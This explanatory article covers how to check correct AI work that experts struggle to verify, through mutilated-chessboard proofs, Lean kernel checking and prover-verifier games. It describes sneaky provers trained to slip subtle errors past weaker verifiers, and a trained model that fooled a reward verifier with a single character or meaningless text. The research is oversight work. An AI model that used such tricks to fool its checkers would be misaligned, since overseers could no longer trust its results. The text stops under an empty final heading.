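# Correct AI Work That Human Experts Cannot Readily Check

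## What makes correct work hard to check

AI systems now produce correct proofs, computer programs and scientific results that experts struggle to check. Some of this work is too long to read, and some is short enough but uses an approach that no person would have taken. This matters because much of human oversight of AI consists of audits, in which a person examines a piece of work to decide whether to rely on it. The problem is older than language models, and a puzzle from the 1940s illustrates most of it.

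### One puzzle, two proofs

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. They cannot. The usual proof uses the colours of the squares. A domino covers one black square and one white one wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting off two black corners leaves 30 black squares and 32 white ones.

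The other way is to try every arrangement. This means laying a domino next to a missing corner, going on to the next empty square, backing up whenever an empty square has no free neighbour left, and stopping once every branch has failed. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes a more efficient version that computers use. Each possible position of a domino gets its own true-or-false variable (112 of them on a full 8×8 board), and logical clauses require exactly one domino on each square. A square in the middle of the board needs seven clauses. One requires at least one of the four dominoes that could cover the square, and the other six each forbid a different pair of them.

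A SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy all such clauses at once, then lays dominoes until it gets stuck. It finds a smaller group of those dominoes that already guarantees failure and adds a clause forbidding that group. In one example from Heule and colleagues, a failed board with 30 dominoes yields a clause about just 14 of them, which rules out every other arrangement containing those 14. When the forbidden groups leave no arrangement to try, no covering exists, and the list of added clauses is the proof.

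Both proofs are correct. A child can follow the colouring proof in a minute or two. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the search proof produced by the solver Kissat for a 20×20 board has more than 65 million clauses. Reading one clause per second, day and night, would take about two years.

A better solver of the same type would not help much. Most SAT solvers are based on a form of reasoning called resolution, and any resolution proof of this puzzle grows exponentially with the size of the board. The colouring proof avoids this growth by using colours, but the clauses mention only squares and dominoes, so a program would have to invent the colours. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1964) noted that the usual argument does not translate readily into formal logic, and conjectured that the problem would be very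 difficult for programs.

### Length, structure and signposts

Length makes correct work hard to check, and some of it is avoidable. Bryant and colleagues describe solver proofs as "totally flat in their structure" because the same pattern of steps recurs with different variables, where a mathematician would prove a lemma once and then cite it. They built a proof format that allows lemmas and tested it on the chessboard problem, together with a cleverer argument that counts dominoes column by column and keeps only the remainder after division by three. The counting argument alone reached boards of 140×140 before the proof passed a million clauses, and adding lemmas raised that to 384×384. Most of the saving came from the counting argument, though lemmas matter more as boards grow. Even with both, one of the checking programs needed over 30,000 seconds for boards much beyond 420×420.

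An unfamiliar structure can also make even a short argument slow to check. Heule and colleagues found a proof of the chessboard result that does not use colours. If a covering contains two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, one can replace them with two vertical dominoes side by side, which fill the same two-by-two block. One can therefore ignore every arrangement that contains the horizontal pair. Similarly, if a horizontal domino sits on top of two vertical ones, one can slide the vertical pair up by one square and put the horizontal domino underneath. Excluding both patterns leaves so few arrangements that an ordinary solver finishes quickly. Heule and colleagues consider this argument as short as the colouring one, but a reader who has seen only the colouring argument will take longer to check it.

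That reader should also check that the swaps cannot go round in a circle, with one undoing another forever. The process must stop because swapping a horizontal pair leaves fewer horizontal dominoes on the board, and the other swap keeps their number but moves one of them down. The argument could have gone wrong at this step, which is easy to miss behind a phrase such as "without loss of generality". A considerate author tells the reader where the hard step is and what to look at there. Without that guidance, even a short proof with an ordinary structure is harder to check.

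Nothing in a list of 65 million clauses marks the important ones, except by accident. Heule and colleagues discovered the swapping argument while studying proofs that a modified solver had produced. They noticed it because a few clauses, only two dominoes long, stood out among much longer ones. There is a little experimental evidence that highlighting what matters helps people with this puzzle. According to *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, more people solved it when the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon made the crucial features of the chessboard more conspicuous. The experiment tested solving, though, and checking somebody else's solution may not work the same way.

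### Short proofs that are hard to check

A short proof isn't always an easy one. An example is the problem of showing that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners. McCarthy recalled, in a later preface to *A tough nut for proof procedures*, that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd offered a proof without colours and called it "non-creative" because it used no idea from outside the problem. A contest followed to find the least creative proof. Marvin Minsky's entry takes two or three sentences. It starts with the diagonal of two squares next to a missing corner. Both squares need dominoes that extend into the next diagonal, which has three squares. That leaves one square there, whose domino extends into the diagonal of four, and so on. The same steps are then repeated from the opposite corner. Together, the two sides cover only six of the eight squares on the long diagonal.

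Minsky's version leaves almost all the steps to "and so on". To be sure of the result, a reader has to carry the count through: 2 dominoes stick out of the first diagonal, then 1, 3, 2, 4 and finally 3, and three from each side make six. The numbers go up and down with no pattern that is obvious at a glance. It also helps to notice that all the squares on such a diagonal have the same colour. The colouring argument is therefore implicit in Minsky's version, but nothing there points to it.

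*Legibility* is how easily a given reader can follow a piece of work and spot any error in it. Work that is legible to a specialist may not be legible to a student or a smaller AI model. *Checkability* is the formal version of the same idea, defined for a particular checker, which may be a program. Work is checkable if the checker accepts correct solutions and nobody can make it accept a wrong one. *Elegance* means shortness, economy of ideas and familiar structure, as judged by experts in the field.

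In practice, a proof can have some of these properties and lack others. A suitable program can check the 65-million-clause proof, but people cannot follow it and it is not elegant. McCarthy's own four-line colouring proof was easy for people to follow but hard to check by machine. *On a Solution of the Mutilated Checkerboard Problem* (Windsteiger, 2001) calls it elegant, but takes twenty pages to present a solution in an automated prover. In *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory*, McCarthy (2001) wrote that he knew of no system that would accept his proof as it stood, although he thought a serious one should. Human readers supply small steps without noticing. For instance, each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each, but only if no dominoes overlap, and a formal proof has to use the lack of overlap explicitly. Proof assistants have since handled the colouring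 argument without trouble.

Experts do not always agree on elegance either. *Notes on tiling with polyominoes* (MacIver, 2018) quotes the mathematician N. S. Mendelsohn, who first solved the puzzle by counting rows. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must also extend into the third, and so on down the board. Adding the seven odd numbers, one for each pair of adjacent rows, gives an odd number of vertical dominoes. Counting columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes too, so the total is even, but covering the board takes 31. Mendelsohn grants that the colouring proof is shorter and needs almost no mathematics, but seriously asks whether the row count might be the better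 solution.

### What an auditor may want to know

Someone who audits a proof may want to know that each step follows from the ones before. For the chessboard search, a program can check this without anyone reading the 65 million clauses, and some checking programs have themselves been formally verified.

The auditor may also want to know whether the proof establishes the right claim, which the checking program cannot determine. Suppose that whoever wrote the clauses forgot to remove the second corner. The board would then have 63 squares, and dominoes cannot cover an odd number of squares. The solver would report that no covering exists, and every step of its proof would be valid, but the theorem would be a different and trivial one. To catch the mistake, a person has to read the clauses that describe the puzzle (2,552 of them on the 20×20 board of Heule and colleagues) or the short program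 that generated them.

The auditor may also want to understand why the result is true. The colouring proof helps a lot with this. It applies unchanged to a board that has lost any two squares of the same colour, and it raises the question of what happens when one square of each colour is removed, in which case a covering always exists. The search gives an answer for only one board and has to be run again if a different pair of squares is removed.

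### What Lean and its kernel do

Much of the recent AI work in mathematics is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The idea goes back about a century. As Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements in which each statement B either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in that form, which would be unbearably long. Lean makes the approach practical by letting programs fill in the small steps.

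Here is the last step of the colouring proof in Lean. If *d* dominoes covered the board, *d* would equal both the number of white squares and the number of black squares.

```
theorem last_step (d : Nat) (white : d = 32) (black : d = 30) : False := by
  omega
```

Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement of the theorem: if a whole number *d* equals both 32 and 30, a contradiction follows. The proof is the single word `omega`, the name of a built-in Lean procedure for whole-number arithmetic. It searches for a proof and writes it out in full detail. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, then checks whether each step follows. It examines only the finished proof, regardless of how that proof was found. A bug in `omega` might stop it from finding a proof, but it could not get a false one past a sound kernel. The kernel is also small enough for other developers to write their own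 version and check the same proof independently.

The kernel checks whether the steps are valid, but not whether the theorem states the intended claim. The theorem above, for example, never mentions a domino. If someone had typed 31 in place of 30, Lean would still have accepted the proof, since no number is both 32 and 31 either, but the theorem would no longer have been about this board. Lean's official language reference also states that the check is meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement matches the intended meaning. In a real project, that statement can depend on dozens of definitions, which a person has to read.

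### Why training can produce such work

Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Suppose a model trained with an outcome reward solves the chessboard puzzle twice, once by arguing from the colours and once by checking thousands of cases. Both attempts get the same score. If checking cases succeeds slightly more often on other puzzles, training will favour it. When the reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts a Lean proof, a well-chosen lemma improves the score only if it helps the model finish the proof, and a helpful comment has no effect on the score.

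Models first learn from human writing and pick up human habits of explanation. An outcome reward doesn't penalize those habits, but it does nothing to preserve them. Nesterov compares these models to neural networks that play chess. Those networks were trained to win and can beat grandmasters, but nobody can tell from the numbers inside one what it has learned about the game. Developers can also reward a model for making its work easy to follow, but they have to choose to. Prover-verifier games, for instance, train a model to convince a weaker checker.

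Rewarding accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted. The Lean reference describes a stricter procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". A trusted person writes the theorem statement separately. A tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it with the kernel, an external checker or both, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. Even this procedure doesn't check whether the person stated the intended theorem correctly.

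### Limited attention

Few people can do this reading, and their time is limited. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a version of this problem that existed in mathematics long before AI, which it calls a "trust bottleneck." No researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and journals they trust. Lean relieves part of this problem because mathematicians can trust a formal proof it has checked, no matter who wrote it. But the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that journal editors also ask whether a paper is interesting, which Lean can't assess.

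A specialist with forty free hours can check forty results that take an hour each, or one that takes forty. If AI models produce results faster and each one takes longer to read, a growing share will be checked less thoroughly, not checked at all, or accepted because the last few were fine. Relying on a track record is reasonable among colleagues, who have reputations to lose and can answer questions about what they meant. A track record is weaker evidence for a model if it comes mainly from problems whose answers a program could score. A specialist who cannot follow a correct result will also struggle to notice when the next one is wrong.

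## Training a solver against a weaker checker

Developers who want to reward a model for checkable work can use a weaker model as the checker, because training involves far too many attempts for people to read. The strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and the weak model, the verifier, judges whether each one is correct. The prover gets a higher reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions. This reward would also favour persuasive tricks, so the verifier has to be trained on wrong solutions that a prover has written to fool it.

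This setup is called a *prover-verifier game*. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, and a team at OpenAI applied it to language models in 2024. The OpenAI experiment is still the main evidence that this kind of training helps human readers as well as the verifier.

### The original game

In the 2021 version, every question is yes-or-no, such as whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The verifier sees the image and a message from the prover. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly, and rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no. In one demonstration by Anil and colleagues, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there.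 If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

A good verifier has two properties, both from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science. *Completeness* means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that always answers yes is complete and one that always answers no is sound.

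### Why the verifier moves first

A player "moves" in this game by settling on a strategy, which for a neural network means fixing its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who moves first and when the players see the question. They looked at each version's equilibria, the states in which neither player gains by changing strategy. Only two versions have equilibria that are all complete and sound. In both, the verifier moves first and sees the question only afterwards.

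The plus-sign example shows why. If the prover has to commit first and its messages differ in any way between images with and without a plus sign, the verifier can learn the difference and answer no for the images without one. The prover therefore does better by sending messages that carry no information, which leaves the verifier guessing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic. If the verifier instead commits first to the rule "look at the coordinates and accept only if there is a plus sign there", the prover's best reply is to send the true coordinates whenever there is a plus sign.

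The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it sees the image. Otherwise its best strategy is to give the right answer for that image without checking anything. If both players move at the same time, the good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends noise, the verifier ignores it, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Verifiers trained this way learned sensible checks on two small algorithmic tasks. These verifiers remained reliable even when Anil and colleagues froze them and optimised the messages directly to convince them. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

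### From yes-or-no answers to written solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to language models. The verifier scores how likely a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is to be correct. One language model plays two prover roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution, and in the sneaky role, when the verifier accepts an incorrect one. For the sneaky role, the model is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point it out.

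"Correct" has a narrow meaning here: the final answer matches the known one. Write correct(x, z) = 1 if solution z to problem x ends in the known answer, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let h and s be the helpful and sneaky provers. The two properties are then:

```
Completeness:  for every problem x,
               correct(x, h(x)) = 1  and  v(x, h(x)) = 1

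Soundness:     for every prover s in the model family and every x,
               if correct(x, s(x)) = 0  then  v(x, s(x)) = 0
```

Soundness covers only provers from the same model family as the helpful one. The restriction is deliberate because the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that people will ask for answers.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to this form of completeness because it requires the helpful prover to be right about every problem. A model could get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the rest. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions.

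The verifier's loss, L, averages its mistakes on helpful and sneaky solutions equally. The prover's reward, R, depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution suits the prover's role:

```
L = ½ · mean of l( v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)) )
  + ½ · mean of l( v(x, s(x)), correct(x, s(x)) )

R = ½ · mean of r( v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)) )
  + ½ · mean of r( v(x, s(x)), 1 − correct(x, s(x)) )
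```

Here l is zero only when the score equals the truth. The function r must be higher for any solution that suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) than for any solution that does not. Among solutions that suit the role, r must increase with the score.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form an equilibrium with some sneaky prover in the game where the verifier moves first. The main step of the proof shows that the verifier gives no credit to any wrong solution at an equilibrium. Its loss there is zero, so it gives no credit to the wrong solutions that the sneaky prover currently writes. If it gave credit to some other wrong solution, the sneaky prover could get more reward by switching to that one, so this would not be an equilibrium.

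The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, but real language models choose words partly at random, and a network of a given size can represent only some functions. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. More importantly for oversight, the proof assumes that the verifier's loss can reach zero, meaning that some available verifier judges every solution perfectly. Nobody can assume this of a verifier much weaker than the prover. The theorem therefore supports the choice of incentives, but experiments are needed to show whether a weak verifier works in practice.

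### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, and added problems written by ChatGPT. They trained the verifier on one half of the combined set and the prover on the other.

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In round 0 these all come from the starting prover. In later rounds, provers from earlier rounds supply some of them. Each prover contributes as many incorrect solutions as correct ones.
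2. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem.
3. The researchers freeze the verifier. The prover also starts from its original weights, and receives a problem from its own half and a random role.
4. The prover writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward solutions more likely.
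5. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Solutions from both roles then go into the verifier's next training set.

Only the collected solutions carry over between rounds. A trick that works in one round becomes a training example for the verifier in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. In the theorem, the verifier's strategy takes into account how the prover will respond to it, but in training the verifier learns only from responses to earlier verifiers.

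### Three ways to reward the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three formulas for the prover's reward. Signed relative convincingness subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. If the result is positive, the solution gets that amount as its reward when it suits the role, and the negative of that amount when it does not. Every other solution gets −1. Correctness-gated convincingness gives the verifier's score if the solution suits the role, and −2 otherwise. The third formula has no roles, and the reward is just the verifier's score.

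The table applies these formulas to a made-up batch of four solutions whose average score is 1. (In practice the verifier's scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Correctness-gated, sneaky | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 3 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
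| Correct, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under signed relative convincingness, a helpful prover is penalized more for a correct but unconvincing solution (−1) than for a wrong but convincing one (−0.5), which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because the reward prioritizes convincingness, and it gave the best results. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

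Correctness-gated convincingness satisfies the theorem's conditions but worked less well than signed relative convincingness. The sneaky prover's task got easier between rounds 1 and 3, and started getting harder again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. They tested this by training a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. With the correctness-gated reward, the classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout training. With signed relative convincingness, it was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance in the last. They had not tuned the settings separately for the correctness-gated reward, which may explain part of the difference.

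A prover rewarded only for the verifier's score eventually exploits the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues ran each round of this training until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then trained the next verifier on the results. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but in a small pilot test, people did not judge the solutions more accurately in later rounds.

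*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of reward verifiers for mathematics, describes a similar collapse in training without a game. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and had done well in ordinary tests. After about 450 training steps, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgments of the same answers. The model being trained had learned to get past the verifier with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text.

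### What human readers could check

In the main experiment, both players came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier's pretraining took about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

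One sample task gives the weights of five animals relative to one another and asks for the weight of a container holding all of them. The proposed solution includes the odd remark that "the pink frog is a green toad" and ends by adding six numbers one at a time. Its answer, 260 pounds, is correct. Anyone who can add could confirm this in a few minutes with a pencil, so most of the difficulty comes from the time limit.

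The comparison model was trained only to produce correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors took longer to judge these solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the project, reports that they also made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

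*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) provides some independent support for this effect. It reports that training for correctness alone lowered the legibility of a model's reasoning by 2.1 points, while a method that trains a model with other models as listeners kept legibility high. This is weaker evidence about people than the contractors' errors are, because the drop is small and a language model did the rating.

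The helpful prover did much better. Contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which OpenAI had lightly trained on human-written derivations, and were correct considerably more often. The game therefore seems to have left legibility where it started while the prover's accuracy rose.

Solutions that are easier to check can be less elegant. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model finds the father's age in two sentences. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover takes nine, repeating each fact from the problem just before using it. A mathematician would probably prefer the shorter version, but a reader can check each step of the longer one without looking back at the question.

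### What the sneaky prover learned

Early in training, the sneaky prover's convincing solutions could be absurd. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade at a charity sale and sells 60% of them. The solution speculates about Alex's motives and relatives for several paragraphs before answering a question about how many glasses are left. By round 3, a typical solution looked like ordinary schoolwork with a mistake in it. In another problem, Tom and Jerry need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds the areas correctly and sets up the right division, but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. With that error, Tom and Jerry need four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

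Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of these solutions separately. The worst portion of each solution still scored very low in later rounds, but the average score rose, so most of the text around the flaw had become sound. A human checker with limited time may therefore read a few steps, find them correct and accept the rest.

Kirchner and colleagues also state in the abstract that people became worse at spotting sneaky solutions over the course of training. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the helpful prover, because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, which they call potentially flawed. The participants judged the solutions in order, starting with round 0, over about a month. Fatigue could therefore have caused some of the decline, or practice could have hidden a larger one. The main experiment assigned solutions in random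 order but did not include the sneaky prover, so the strongest human data do not show how well people would judge solutions meant to deceive them.

### How weak the verifier can be

The results depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. Training went similarly with verifiers of between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable with one at a ten-thousandth. In a sample from that run, the prover answers the question about the age of Shawna's father by repeatedly writing that it will define "useful concepts", then concluding that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". Training a prover to be legible to a very weak checker evidently does not always make it legible to people.

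Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also warn that they did not tune the settings for each size, so either failure might be avoidable.

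Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate provers purely to attack the verifiers. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after round 0, within a limit of 8,000 training steps, while one with a thousandth stayed vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. The researchers tried only a few kinds of attack, and withstanding those falls well short of soundness as defined, which requires a verifier to withstand every prover in the family.

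The failure of the smallest verifier is the more worrying one for human oversight. Because models keep getting stronger and their human readers do not, a verifier chosen to resemble a person may eventually also be too weak for the game to work. Kirchner and colleagues measured the gap between solver and verifier in pretraining compute, which cannot be converted into a measure of human ability, so their experiment gives no estimate of when that would happen.

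### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee report that the helpful prover, trained to be checkable as well as correct, solved about 60% of the grade-school problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. This loss of accuracy from training for checkability is called the *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI's summary, the helpful prover achieved half the accuracy gain of the model trained only for correctness. Together, the two descriptions imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

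The loss of accuracy from training for legibility may be smaller than this. The helpful prover had to solve a problem and explain it in the same text, so rough work that helped it find the answer would have lowered the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a separate model could rewrite finished solutions for the reader. Kim and Lee suspect that their re-run of the original game lost accuracy partly because the prover could not reason before writing its proof.

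The comparison could also make the game look better than it is, because it leaves out a correctness-only model whose training was stopped early. Correctness-only training damaged legibility gradually, so stopping it early would have produced a less accurate model whose solutions were easier to follow. If that model had reached 60% accuracy while remaining legible, the game would have gained nothing. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier, but they knew of no principled way to choose when.

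Kim and Lee's re-run used much smaller models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, on another enlarged version of the same grade-school problems. The starting model solved 9.6% of the test problems. Training for correct answers raised this to 57.0%, while training with their version of the original game raised it to only 22.3%. The gain from the game was about a quarter of the gain from training for correct answers, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment.

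This is better evidence that a tax exists than of how large it is. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, so the two were much closer in size than the pairs that worked best at OpenAI. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

### The limits of a single message

In both the original game and OpenAI's version, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (ICLR 2025) that this protocol is weak in theory. With only one message and a verifier that must never be fooled, as the theorem by Anil and colleagues requires, the game can handle only claims that have a certificate the verifier can check directly, a class of problems known as NP. A verifier that asks follow-up questions and tolerates some chance of error can in principle check a class called PSPACE,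 which most computer scientists believe is much larger.

The theorem's guarantee fails if some error is allowed. Hammond and Adam-Day show this with a game that has four possible inputs. The correct answer is yes for two of them, and one of those two comes up most of the time. A verifier that minimises its average loss can then do well by answering yes to almost everything, including most inputs where the correct answer is no. This is an equilibrium, but the verifier is not sound. The players have no incentive to use the reliable protocol that exists for the same problem.

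The counterexample is consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a verifier that can reach zero loss. But their training also minimises average loss with an imperfect verifier, and the counterexample shows how a low average can hide unreliable judgments on rare cases, which may matter most to an auditor. Hammond and Adam-Day propose judging the verifier by its worst-case performance instead, and letting it exchange several messages with the prover.

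To test several protocols on code, they had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of two human-written solutions to each programming problem, typically by changing about seven characters. A GPT-4o prover then argued about the code with a GPT-4o-mini verifier. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the multi-message protocols did best, improving accuracy by around 11%.

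Some of that advantage may come from a weak baseline. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected a training flaw that had made verifiers reject too often, the verifier working alone also became much more accurate. The experiment took the idea beyond grade-school arithmetic, but it measured whether a weak model could judge existing code correctly. The prover did not learn to write code that people find easier to review.

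*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) develops the multi-message approach for conversations with language models. The verifier chooses each question based on the answers so far, possibly with some randomness, and keeps a private record that the prover cannot see. The verifier's standard for accepting an answer is fixed, so the prover cannot persuade it to lower that standard.

### What later experiments kept

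Other work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used parts of the game to train better verifiers or more accurate solvers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, keeps something like the sneaky prover and drops the helpful one. Its generator earns +1 for an incorrect reasoning step that the verifier accepts, 0 for an incorrect step that the verifier catches, and −1 for a correct step. The verifier earns +1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one. This trains the verifier on individual steps, whereas the OpenAI version judged whole solutions by their final answers. A program decides whether each step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution, so the method still needs a trusted solution.

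*$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model on code as both solver and verifier. The solver earns a reward if its solution passes all the tests, and the verifier earns one for scores that match the test results. Without precautions, this kind of joint training can collapse. The verifier may give every solution a safe middling score, which can be remedied by rewarding only scores near 0 or 1. Or, if the verifier often has to judge pairs of wrong solutions, the solver may start submitting empty programs, because the verifier can score those perfectly. Rewarding solutions for being easy to check could also encourage empty programs.

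None of these experiments tested whether people could check the results more easily. The evidence on human readers still comes from the 2024 study, which tested hurried contractors on one easy set of problems. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their method also needs known answers during training and suits only subjects in which a written argument can support a conclusion. Some of the known answers they used may be wrong, since ChatGPT wrote some of the problems.

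Judging solutions by their final answers creates another problem in mathematics. A solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step counts as correct, so the verifier learns to accept it. That may be tolerable for a question about gallons of paint, but when the task is to prove a theorem, the conclusion is known in advance and an auditor has to check the steps.

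## Solving first and rewriting for the reader afterwards

In the prover-verifier games described so far, one model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee divide these jobs between two models. They first train a *solver* only to get answers right, then freeze it and train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. This should avoid the legibility tax, because the solver can reason in any way that works. However, the reader now checks the translator's text instead of the reasoning that produced the answer.

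### A game with a translator

The translator reads the problem and the solver's solution, then plays one of two roles. The faithful role is to argue convincingly for the solver's answer, right or wrong, and the sneaky role is to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee show the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. The verifier scores translations from both roles.

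Write s(x) for the solver's solution to problem x, and t(x) for the faithful translation of it. The game is meant to produce three properties:

```
Faithfulness:  for every problem x,
               t(x) has the same final answer as s(x)

Completeness:  for every problem x,
               if correct(x, t(x)) = 1  then  v(x, t(x)) = 1

Soundness:     for every problem x and every solution z,
               if correct(x, z) = 0  then  v(x, z) = 0
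```

Completeness here covers only correct answers, unlike in OpenAI's version, because the translator has to keep the answers of a frozen solver that is sometimes wrong. But soundness is stricter, because the verifier must reject every wrong solution, not only those from the prover's own model family.

Kim and Lee prove that a verifier and a translator have all three properties exactly when they form an equilibrium with some sneaky translator in the game where the verifier moves first. The proof resembles the earlier one but adds two steps. First, it shows that an unfaithful translation cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the translator would always earn more by restoring the solver's answer. Second, it covers problems that the solver gets wrong. Both translators then argue for wrong answers, the verifier gives both a score of 0, and neither can raise its score by rewording. Like the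 earlier theorem, this one assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

### Why the reward changes sign

During training, the verifier still makes mistakes, and a reward for convincing it could teach the faithful translator to exploit them. Suppose the solver answers 126 when the correct answer is 168. The faithful translator has to keep 126. If it got a higher reward for making 126 look right, it would learn to make wrong answers convincing, as the sneaky translator does.

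Kim and Lee therefore reverse the sign of the faithful translator's reward when the solver is wrong. The translator is not told whether the solver is wrong, so ideally it learns a way of writing that makes a solution look right exactly when it is right. The theorem's reward has no such reversal and does not need one, because every wrong answer scores 0 at equilibrium.

In each training step the translator writes four versions of a solution. The training program rescales the verifier's scores for the four so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If v′ is a version's rescaled score, its reward is:

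```
−2     if the version does not suit the role
−2     if it suits the role but v′ ≤ 0
−v′    if it suits the role and v′ > 0, but the role is
       faithful and the solver was wrong
 v′    otherwise
```

Four faithful versions might have scores of 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.2 for how convincing they are. If the solver was right, the first version gets a reward of 1.4 and the second 0.4. If the solver was wrong, they get −1.4 and −0.4, so the less convincing of the two gets the higher reward.

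The formula as printed also gives −2 to the other two versions, even when the solver was wrong and an auditor would want an unconvincing text. With four versions, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer earns more than a below-average one. The version that scores just above average earns the most. The reversal therefore discourages very persuasive defences of wrong answers but doesn't encourage the translator to make the errors obvious.

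### Accuracy after translation

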